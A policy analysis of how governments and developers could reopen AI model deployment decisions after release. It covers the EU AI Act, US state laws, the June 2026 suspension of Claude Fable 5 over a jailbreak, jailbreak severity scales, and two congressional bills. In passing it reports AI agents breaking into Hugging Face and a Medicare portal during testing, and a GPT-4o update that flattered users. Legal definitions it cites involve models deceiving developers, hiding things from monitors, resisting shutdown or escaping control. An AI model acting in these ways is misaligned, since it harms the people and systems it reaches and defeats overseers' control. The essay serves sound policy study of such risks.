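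The AI Office can also close a case by making a company's promises binding. Under the new Article 75b, it may reopen the case if the facts have materially changed, the company breaks its promises, or the company supplied incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. The last two grounds closely resemble the two exceptions in American foreign-investment law. The first goes further and would probably cover Heron. If Heron's developer had settled a case with the AI Office in month five, the office could reopen it after the discovery in month eight, even though nobody had lied.

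### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and protect their models against theft. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes how they can do this. The code is voluntary, but companies can follow it to show that they comply with the Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, while Meta declined.

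Companies that sign must give the AI Office a Model Report, which explains why they consider a model's risks acceptable. They must update it when they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined that explanation. The Code's examples of such grounds include:

- a material change in what the model can do, for instance through further training, new tools or more computing power per answer
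- a material change in how people use it or build it into other systems
- a serious incident or near miss involving the model or a similar one
- better test methods, or other evidence that the earlier assessment was materially wrong

Heron would meet the first of these and probably the last. The list therefore covers discoveries that Article 73 would miss.

If the company is changing the model, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the changed version. For other triggers, it only has to finish within a reasonable time. The most capable models also need an updated report at least every six months. OpenAI's six-month check, with its three exemptions, follows this rule.

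The Code has the same two-, ten- and fifteen-day limits for reporting incidents as Article 73, and adds a five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches. After the first report, the company must send updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

A Model Report informs the AI Office but doesn't change what is on sale. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to use *Article 93* to request that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall its model. A developer that ignores such a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An independent scientific panel can alert the AI Office to a dangerous model, so the team that tested Heron could take its results to the panel.

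The mildest measure against risk has the strictest test. The Commission can request a reduction in risk only after its evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. It can apparently request a withdrawal whenever it finds this "necessary and appropriate", though a court would surely expect good evidence for such a drastic step.

The Commission can also accept binding promises from the developer and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Unlike Article 75b, Article 93 doesn't list any grounds for reopening such a settlement. A developer might argue that this makes the settlement final, and no court has yet ruled on that.

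### How small is a small update?

The rule on substantial modification compares a changed system with its assessed version. General-purpose assistants have no assessed version, because the Act doesn't require a conformity assessment for them. So OpenAI's April 2025 update, which made GPT-4o flatter users, would not have counted as a substantial modification of ChatGPT, however much it changed the model's behaviour. But a hiring tool built on GPT-4o might have needed a new assessment after the same update.

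Updates are much more common than new models. *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*, by the nonprofit The Future Society, classified 143 updates by five developers between October 2023 and January 2025. About 61% could have increased systemic risk, but this category is broad and includes any update that adds features or brings a model to more users, such as a web search function or an iPhone app. About 5% focused on safety. The accuracy results are more useful. On average, updated models were 10% more accurate than the original releases on graduate-level questions and 32% more accurate on mathematics.

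The Future Society proposes a full risk assessment for updates that add capabilities or features or extend a model to new platforms, and a light one or none for minor improvements. This would save a lot of work, but someone has to classify each update before its release. OpenAI's tests of the GPT-4o update looked good, so the company would presumably have classified it as minor. A rule based on an update's expected effects relies on tests that may miss problems. Monitoring after release and a quick way to restore the old version would have helped more in that case.

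Under the Commission's guidelines, an outside company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes responsible for the result if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used in the original training. Computing power is easier to measure than behaviour, but this threshold would miss the gains that Davidson and colleagues estimated from better prompting and tools, which need little computing power.

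Small updates also add up. Suppose a company updates its hiring tool every month, and each update changes the share of qualified older applicants that it wrongly rejects by half a percentage point. A rule that requires a new assessment only when a version differs from the previous one by more than two points would never apply. If each update changes the rate by $d$ points, always in the same direction, the total change after $n$ updates is $nd$, or 12 points after two years. If the direction is random, the typical change is about

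$$d\sqrt{n}$$

which is about 2.4 points after two years. Even random changes would probably take the tool past the two-point limit if the company compared it with the version it originally assessed.

CERRE suggests a periodic check of this kind to see whether a series of small updates amounts to a substantial modification. It adds that the authorities should weigh the benefit against the cost to companies. That cost seems modest if the company keeps the original test set and runs it again. Small updates that add up are one of the few problems that a fixed review date would catch and a rule based on individual changes cannot.

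### Three American states

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its heaviest duties fall on developers of very large models with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish and follow a safety framework, and publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified model. New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, and Illinois's SB 315 follow the same pattern, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes.

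| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | From 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

California and Illinois shorten the deadline to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen’s landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks* gives the Illinois deadlines.

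California's short list of critical incidents covers stolen or altered model parameters and loss of control over a model, but only if someone dies or is injured. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the California Assembly describes as one that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can count even if nobody is hurt, provided that the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The discovery about Heron fits none of these categories. An event like the break-in at the Australian Medicare portal probably doesn't either, in which case the 15-day deadline would not have made OpenAI report the break-in sooner.

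Developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. This gives officials an unusual view of internal deployment, but the public can't obtain these summaries or the incident reports through records requests. CalMatters (2025) reports that legislators and the governor may receive the contents of incident reports, possibly with parts removed. The office must also publish an anonymised yearly summary from 2027.

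In November 2026, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) examined how California is putting the law into practice in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment. They see SB 53 mainly as a way to gather evidence for later policy. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and the government checks their claims. More than a year after the law passed, they still treat some basic matters as open, including which companies it should cover, how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. They want California to improve its capacity to evaluate models and to ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents. Their report gives more guidance than measurement, so it's too early to tell whether the law has made any deployed model safer. (Some of the contributors have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI or the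 state office that receives the reports.)

Compliance checks are the weak part of these laws so far. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and relies on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Illinois is the first state to require outside audits, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* explains that the auditors will judge whether a company substantially complies with the law and whether its internal controls work. A company could pass such an audit by faithfully following a weak framework.

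None of the three laws sets up a procedure for ordering a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. New York's legislature passed a ban on releasing models that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed it. Proposed federal emergency powers would let officials intervene, but Congress hasn't enacted them.

The state laws can still affect a deployment decision indirectly, because a developer that violates its own published framework can be fined. If Heron's developer had promised in its framework to suspend the model within a week of a finding like this one, and then didn't, California's attorney general could seek a penalty. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have made no such promise about their public models. A company that made one could later remove it, as long as it published the revised framework and its reasons within 30 days.

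## What happened when the US government reopened the release of Claude Fable 5?

The US federal government took Claude Fable 5 off the market in June 2026, three days after its release. It had no AI law that set out how to order a model's withdrawal, and instead used export controls, which usually restrict sales of weapons, advanced chips and similar goods to foreign buyers. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), this was the first known use of those powers against a particular frontier model.

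### A review that stops at release

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, after refusing to sign an earlier draft in May. The final version lets developers voluntarily give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, based on a classified test of how well they can attack computer systems.

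The cut from the draft's 90 days to 30 may be smaller than it looks, because the two periods end at different points. The draft's 90 days ended at a model's wider release, according to Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*. The 30 days end when the first outside partners get the model, which could be weeks before the public does.

If the tests aren't finished when the 30 days end, the developer can apparently release the model anyway. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) adds that a developer who did so without the government's approval could face legal and financial retaliation.

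The order contains no procedure for reviewing a model again after release. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), earlier voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology access to major new models both before and after public release, though access alone doesn't let anyone restrict a model.

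The order's statement that it does not authorise any mandatory licence applies only to the section on frontier models. Another clause in the Federal Register text preserves any powers departments have under other laws, including the Commerce Department's power over exports.

### From release to restoration

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defending important software. American and British government testers tried to defeat Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. CEPA, a Washington think tank, describes the model as "reviewed and cleared" by the government, although no American official had the formal power to clear it.

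Researchers at Amazon then found a way past one of the safeguards. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, but also develops competing models. Its chief executive reportedly passed the finding to the Treasury secretary. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes a 24-hour scramble that ended in the order. Officials first asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily. Anthropic refused, according to a Politico report cited in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

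At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence before any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, could use either model in any country. It had 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), and faced criminal and civil penalties if it didn't. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

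| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | Trump signs Executive Order 14409 |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | Commerce imposes export controls; Anthropic suspends both models for all users |
| 26 June | Commerce lets a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access to Fable 5 |

The list of 26 June included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Lutnick kept the right to change it "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). After the controls ended, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over which other partners could have Mythos 5.

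### How serious was the failure?

David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser until March, gave the fullest public statement of the government's case. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises his claims that a credible partner of both the government and Anthropic had demonstrated a grave weakness, that Anthropic had refused either to fix it or to pull the model, and that the export control was a reluctant last resort. A senior official, speaking to Lawrence (2026) for *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, blamed the company's "recklessness" in handling the concern.

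Anthropic replied that weaker models could provide everything the researchers had obtained. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company repeated the work with less capable models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and that these models matched Fable's main results. All eight models it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, reproduced one further result.

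The company also argued that the researchers had got through only the outer edge of its protection. Anthropic sets its filters to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that dangerous ones are less likely to slip through. A user who gets past this safety margin may still be unable to get dangerous help. No tester had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5.

Anthropic stood to benefit from these conclusions, and outsiders can't check them against the Amazon report because it isn't public. But the company named the models it tested, and the government has published no evidence that contradicts it, so the failure looks minor based on what is public.

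Anthropic nevertheless trained a new filter with the government's help that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. If one attempt in 100 got through and attempts were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. That figure probably overstates the danger, since Anthropic also looks for patterns of misuse and says what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker.

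The repair also makes the filter flag more harmless requests during ordinary programming work, though Anthropic hasn't said how many more. When the filter blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead, and it is one of the models that Anthropic says could do the same thing. So by the company's account, the repair made programmers' work slightly worse and probably added little safety.

The Commerce Department has its own testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, it is awkward for the department, because the old safeguards were in place when Lutnick sent his letter. But strong safeguards can still have gaps, and a statement from CAISI itself would be better evidence than Anthropic's account.

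### Could export law do this?

Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" notice, which privately tells a single company that it now needs a licence for something. The department has often used such notices to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) describes the tool as familiar but the breadth of this order as unprecedented.

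The letter cited a rule about military intelligence in a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but it restricted foreign nationals from every country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also gives reasons to doubt that using a model over the internet counts as exporting it. The user sends a question and gets an answer, but never receives the model's parameters. The department has treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules, and said in 2016 that seeing something briefly isn't necessarily a "release" of the technology.

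The department could answer that foreign companies can copy much of a model's ability by training their own models on its answers, a practice Anthropic itself has complained about. Rozenshtein finds the legal framework at least plausible, since some of a model's answers might count as controlled technology. But he notes that in January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which would hardly have been necessary if existing law already covered it.

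Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June, arguing that no statute allowed the order. The controls ended a week later, so the courts may never have to rule on that argument.

### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI had planned to release its GPT-5.6 models to everyone on 26 June, but at the government's request it gave them only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI objected in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* that this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default. The administration approved a broad launch in early July, and OpenAI set it for 9 July (Holmberg 2026, *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*).

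The delay lasted 13 days, not much less than Fable's suspension, but it did less damage because no customer lost a product already in use. This is an advantage of reviewing a model before release, though the government's prelaunch tests of Fable hadn't prevented its later suspension.

The framework that Trump had ordered was due on 1 August. An official said it was finished (CBS News, 2026, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*), but the White House wouldn't disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Officials met large technology companies on 4 August, and some details emerged, including an exemption for lower-cost open models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*).

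By September a coalition of groups from the left and right was asking the government to publish the framework. Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that secrecy favours the big companies that have read the rules, since officials left most open-source developers out of the preview. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covers and whether a participating company may still share its models with other governments. The order has no procedure for reviewing a model after release, and outsiders cannot tell whether the framework includes one.

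Some secrecy makes sense, because publishing a test of hacking ability could help attackers or let developers train for the test. But Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* suggests that the government could keep the test questions secret and still publish a rough threshold of computing power or capability. Developers would then at least know whether to expect a review.

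### Is this licensing?

The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes the result as involuntary licensing in which nobody, including the administration, knows what a company must do to get approval. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) reaches much the same conclusion from the political left. It argues that the order, the action against Anthropic and the request to OpenAI together created a licensing regime, though no single step did. It concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and another administration might have done something similar.

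The administration argues that the framework is voluntary and that the export controls answered a specific danger. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, defended the June letter before a House committee in July, saying that the department had acted on its own evaluation of the risks and that he didn't think more regulation "equates to more national security". But according to S&P Global (2026), he also said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the path in the executive order, a warning that makes it hard to call that path voluntary.

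Later events give the defenders slightly more support. On 30 September, Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI had signed a joint commitment to independent audits and stronger internal controls. The government was evidently still willing to rely on companies' promises for at least part of its policy.

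Critics of the June order also disagree about what should replace it. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* treats flaws that need patching as normal in software and objects to the government having a kill switch at all. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* accepts that truly dangerous models probably need government oversight, but objects that officials acted without a formal testing process or agreed thresholds. Anthropic's position is close to Transformer's. The company thinks the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process set out in law.

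Lutnick's letter explicitly required a licence for Fable 5, so that release was clearly subject to licensing. Whether GPT-5.6 was too is harder to say. OpenAI could legally have refused the government's request, but two weeks earlier it had watched Anthropic refuse one and lose its product the same week. The critics are right that the government had gained effective control over both releases. But the arrangement offered less security than an ordinary licence, which has published conditions and can usually be relied on until something specified goes wrong. When Lutnick relaxed the controls on 26 June, he kept the right to tighten them again if circumstances changed.

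### How well did the reopening work?

The US government acted about a day after the problem reached senior officials, whereas the FDA took four years to withdraw Makena after its failed trial. An emergency power over a hosted model can work almost immediately, and if the model had been Heron, with its working attacks on water plants, an answer within hours would have been valuable. The government was this fast partly because it skipped checks. Kessler confirmed that the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications, hadn't gone through their usual process, and said the rules didn't require it. It is also unclear whether anyone independent had verified Amazon's claim before the government acted.

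The department gave almost no reasons. Lutnick didn't explain in his letter why the restrictions were necessary, according to Bloomberg's account, carried by News Times as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had received only verbal evidence of the problem by then. Anthropic could start work on a repair because it had seen a report it believed was the basis of the order. A developer without that report would have had to guess what to fix.

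Nor did the department publish a standard of proof. On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick what evidence he had required and whether other public models had the same ability. Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) also asks whether the department had tested all models against the same standard. That comparison matters a great deal, because withdrawing one model achieves little if an attacker can switch to another. Anthropic warned that its treatment, applied to everyone, would essentially halt new releases across the industry. This follows if any narrow jailbreak is enough, since every developer's safeguards have some, but the government has never said that this was its standard. (Anthropic and several partners have since proposed a scale for rating how severe a jailbreak is.)

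Without a standard, it was harder to rule out that the June order came from a grudge against Anthropic. The Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" earlier in the year, after it refused to allow some military and surveillance uses of its models, and the two sides were still in court. The defence secretary publicly celebrated the order. Rasser argues that the process was bad even if the government's technical case was sound, which seems right. Written findings would have protected both the company and honest officials, who would have been less open to this suspicion.

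An appeal was unlikely to succeed. The 2018 statute behind the export rules exempts decisions made under it from most of the usual rules for challenging federal agencies in court. A company or customer can still argue that the department exceeded its powers, as Legion did, but such a lawsuit is slow. Anthropic got its models back by negotiating for about two and a half weeks. A small developer probably couldn't get cabinet members to negotiate the way a company valued at nearly $1 trillion can.

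The letter applied the licence requirement "until further notice" and set no date or test for ending it. Officials didn't seem to agree on what would end it. Sacks had described a weakness that Anthropic needed to fix. Another official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, which no filter could achieve. Besides a fix, Anthropic eventually promised the government expanded access to future models before release, dedicated staff, computing power for research and prompt notice of significant jailbreaks. These are mostly sensible safety measures, but Anthropic couldn't bargain freely over them after losing its best product.

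Rasser would give a new agency 72 hours to check an urgent claim. The agency could then impose a temporary restriction, but would have to justify it in writing within 30 days or let it lapse. The government would bear the burden of proof, and a court would review the restriction. His timetable could have kept Fable restricted for longer than the real order did. The remedy would have differed more than the timing, because he thinks a narrow jailbreak should lead to a patch and closer monitoring while the model stays on sale.

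The lack of a narrower remedy hurt users. Anthropic says it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people. Legion told the court that losing access was making its business less viable, and organisations that used Mythos 5 to find weaknesses in their own software lost it for at least two weeks. Companies whose software called either model had to find and reroute those calls, and some may have needed to validate the replacement. The order also barred Anthropic's foreign researchers from the models. Rozenshtein thought this could exclude some of the people needed to fix the problem.

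The damage would have been much worse if the order had come later. Because Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, few customers could have built anything important on it, and most could go back to the model they had used the week before. A hospital that had relied on Heron for eight months might not have had a tested replacement.

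## What evidence should reopen a decision, and who should decide?

The Commerce Department took Fable 5 offline without publishing how much evidence it had required. A law could set that standard in advance, though it would probably need separate standards for reviewing a decision and for restricting a model. A review mostly takes staff time, so fairly weak evidence should be enough to start one. Restricting a model that people depend on can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so it should require stronger evidence. If a law sets one standard for both, regulators will tend to shut models down too easily or ignore early warnings.

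### What each trigger misses

| Trigger | What it misses | How someone could abuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar date | Anything that comes to light between reviews | A developer holds back a bad result until just after the review |
| Capability finding | Harm from ordinary abilities used on a large scale | A developer tests half-heartedly, or a rival "discovers" an ability that most models have |
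| Safeguard failure | Misbehaviour that no user provoked | A rival publicises a trivial jailbreak |
| Incident | Dangers that haven't hurt anyone yet | A developer classes the event as a test |
| Modification | Discoveries about an unchanged model | A developer splits a large update into small ones |

A calendar date is the hardest of these triggers to manipulate, because the review happens even if nobody admits a problem. But reviewers may still look only where they expect trouble, as Anthropic did in February 2026, when its scheduled report missed that filters were off on its contractor platforms.

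Capability findings usually give the earliest warning. They also depend most on the developer's effort, so a law that relies on them needs a separate duty to test.

Safeguard failures are too common to justify reopening a decision every time. If any jailbreak could reopen a decision, every frontier model would be under permanent review. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. The institute took hours to find a jailbreak for Fable 5 that worked in a single exchange, and days to extend it to longer tasks in which the model acts as an agent.

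Incidents are the clearest evidence that a danger is real, but they come after other kinds of evidence. Which events count as incidents also depends on how the term is defined. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and the Medicare portal during training or testing, so a law that excluded events during tests could miss both.

### Two tests from nuclear regulation

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has demanding tests both for outsiders who want to reopen a case and for its own staff when they want to change the rules for an existing plant. (A 2025 executive order told the NRC to revise its regulations by November 2026, so some details of these long-standing rules may change.)

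Before the NRC licenses a plant, local residents or campaign groups can contest the application at a hearing. Once the hearing record has closed, anyone who wants to add new evidence must meet three conditions:

- They must raise the matter promptly, although the NRC may accept a late request if the issue is "exceptionally grave".
- The evidence must concern a significant safety or environmental issue.
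- It must show that the result would probably have been materially different if the NRC had known about it from the start.

They also need sworn statements from experts or people with direct knowledge of the facts.

The requirement of a different result would work well for AI. Heron would easily meet it, because the regulator approved Heron on the understanding that it could only assist skilled attackers. The Amazon researchers' finding about Fable 5 probably wouldn't meet it, because one more minor jailbreak would hardly have changed the decision. The British institute had already found a jailbreak when Anthropic released the model, and Anthropic says weaker models could do everything in the Amazon report.

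The demand for expert evidence is harsher on a nuclear plant's neighbours, who can't test the reactor themselves, than on outside AI researchers, who can test public models. But those researchers can't test a model that a company uses only internally.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's "backfit" rule limits what the agency can demand of a plant it has already licensed. The agency normally has to show that a new requirement would substantially increase safety and that the benefit justifies the cost. It doesn't have to weigh the cost if the change is necessary for "adequate protection" of the public, or to make the plant comply with existing rules. A federal appeals court struck down an earlier version of the rule in 1987 because it could have let the agency consider costs even when deciding what adequate protection required. The court upheld a revised version two years later.

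In March 2012, a year after the Fukushima disaster in Japan, the NRC used the adequate-protection exception to order American plants to prepare portable equipment and other measures to keep reactors cool if they lost power. The exception allowed the NRC to issue the order without first showing that the benefits exceeded the costs.

A similar rule for AI would treat the water-plant finding as a matter of adequate protection. The extra filter that Anthropic added to Fable 5 would have to pass the cost test, and it might fail, since Anthropic itself says the filter adds little safety. The rule's weakness is that the NRC interprets "adequate protection" case by case. An AI regulator with the same discretion could avoid the cost test by calling almost any demand necessary for adequate protection.

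### Grading a jailbreak

If safeguard failures are to reopen decisions, someone has to separate the serious ones from the rest. After the Fable 5 episode, Anthropic published a draft scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores each jailbreak on four questions:

- **Capability gain:** how far does it take an attacker beyond the tools they already have?
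- **Breadth:** how many different kinds of attack does it work for?
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill does it take to turn the jailbreak into a working attack?
- **Discoverability:** how easily can an attacker get hold of the technique?

The scores add up to a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however easy it is to use. Scorers may raise the calculated level, for instance if no quick repair exists, but they may not lower it.

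Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. The example assumes that no other tool could find the flaw that month, so a jailbreak that got a model to find it would have rated as serious. The same jailbreak would rate zero today, because every security scanner already detects the flaw. By Anthropic's account of the Amazon report, the Fable 5 jailbreak would also score zero or close to it for capability gain.

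Adding the scores can hide important differences. One jailbreak might score 4 for giving experts a major new ability, but 0 on the other three questions because it works on only one flaw, takes great skill to use and remains secret. Another might score 1 on all four questions. Both total 4 and start at the same level, though most security staff would surely worry about them in different ways. The power to raise a level helps here if someone uses it.

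A bigger problem is that the scale compares each model with whatever else is available. If three companies release models with the same dangerous ability, each can point to the other two and give its own jailbreaks a low score. That comparison makes sense when a regulator is considering whether to withdraw one model, since attackers could switch to another, but it would be misleading if the regulator wanted to know whether all three were too dangerous.

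The scale also doesn't yet specify when a government should act. Anthropic promises to begin preliminary repairs to its own models as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the highest severity, and has set up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. In late November 2026, Anthropic still described the scale as an early draft.

CNAS would have the government do the grading. Its four measures overlap with Anthropic's but include "depth", meaning whether a jailbreak lasts through a long conversation or an extended task. CAISI (the Commerce Department's testing centre) and the National Security Agency would receive reports, reproduce each attack, try it on other companies' models and then recommend a response proportionate to the risk. That would take the grading away from the company whose model failed. It would also have answered the main factual question about Fable 5, whether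 other public models could do the same thing.

### How likely must the danger be?

Officials often have to act before they know whether a warning is true. Suppose that taking a model offline for 18 days would cost its users and developer $20 million a day, or $360 million in total. If the warning is true and nobody acts, an attack will cause $10 billion of harm, all of which the suspension would prevent. (All these numbers are invented.) A measure that costs $C$ and prevents a share $s$ of a harm $H$ is worthwhile on average if the probability that the warning is true exceeds

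$$\frac{C}{sH}$$

For the suspension, that is $360 million divided by $10 billion, or 3.6%.

If the developer could instead switch off just the tools that the attack needs, this would cost $36 million and prevent 90% of the harm, making it worthwhile at probabilities above 0.4%. The full suspension would cost another $324 million and prevent another $1 billion of harm, so it is the better choice only at probabilities above 32.4%.

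| Probability that the warning is true | Best response |
|---|---|
| Below 0.4% | Leave the model alone |
| 0.4% to 32.4% | Narrow fix |
| Above 32.4% | Full suspension |

The table omits the 3.6% threshold because that threshold matters only if there is no narrow fix. An official who compares suspension only with doing nothing would suspend the model at a probability of 5%, even though the narrow fix would be much better value.

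A quick check of the evidence can change what the developer should do. Suppose that 1% of warnings like this one are true, and that an independent test confirms 90% of true warnings but also 5% of false ones. One positive test raises the probability that the warning is true from 1% to about 15%, and a second raises it to about 77%. The developer should therefore apply the narrow fix as soon as the report arrives, keep it in place after the first positive test, and take the model offline after the second. This assumes that the tests are independent, because two teams that used the same faulty set-up would make the same mistake.

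The results also depend heavily on how much harm the suspension would prevent. If attackers could get nearly the same help from other models, and suspending this one prevented only 3% of the harm, suspension wouldn't be worthwhile even if the warning were certainly true. If the possible harm were $1 billion instead of $10 billion, the narrow fix would be worthwhile when the warning had more than a 4% chance of being true, and full suspension would never be the better choice.

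An estimate of the harm from a new kind of cyberattack could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. The calculation also leaves out who bears the costs and whether a harsh response would make developers less willing to report problems. The calculation is more useful for comparing possible responses than for setting an exact percentage in law.

### Two bills in Congress

Two bipartisan bills would give the US government a specific power to restrict AI models. The trigger would be danger under the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) and events under the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026).

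| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Commerce secretary | Homeland security secretary |
| Trigger | Imminent catastrophic risk | A "covered incident" that has occurred |
| Do events in tests count? | They can | No |
| Length of an order | 45 days, then up to 90 days at a time | No set limit |
| First appeal | Company has 10 days to request a hearing; decision within 30 days | Company has 48 hours to seek reconsideration; answer within five days |
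| Burden of proof | On the government | Not stated |
| Court review | After a final order | Company has 60 days from the order to apply |
| Maximum civil fine for defying an order | $10 million a day | $20 million a day |

Under the FRONTIER Act, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon (including a cyberweapon), committing certain crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. "Imminent" means "present or impending".

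The secretary could issue a provisional order based on a preliminary judgment. The company would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too urgent. The order would have to state its basis and what would end it. To extend the order beyond 45 days, the secretary would need a written finding of fact, and each renewal would need a new one. At the hearing, the government would have to show the company all the information it relied on and prove that "adequate evidence" supports the order, though the bill's definitions don't specify how much evidence is adequate.

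Under the AI Kill Switch Act, large developers would have to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their models. The secretary could order them to do so if a model interferes with an instruction to shut it down, causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage through unintended behaviour, hides something from a monitoring system, or escapes control. If the secretary doesn't answer a request for reconsideration within five days, the request counts as denied.

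Both bills were introduced in the House on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists that bill as H.R. 9925 and shows that it was referred to two committees. In August, Ted Lieu, who wrote the other bill with Nathaniel Moran, urged Congress to pass it before the end of the year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that committees approved 11 other or related AI measures over the summer, but none had reached a vote of the full House by mid-September. Neither bill is law, and both will have to be reintroduced if they don't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

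### Fable 5 and Heron under the two bills

On the public evidence, Fable 5 probably didn't pose an imminent catastrophic risk. The Amazon researchers got it to identify some software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one, which is far from causing $1 billion in damage. But Anthropic's preferred argument, that other companies' AI models give the same answers, might not have settled the matter. The FRONTIER Act excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible from "a source other than a foundation model", and those other models may not count as such a source.

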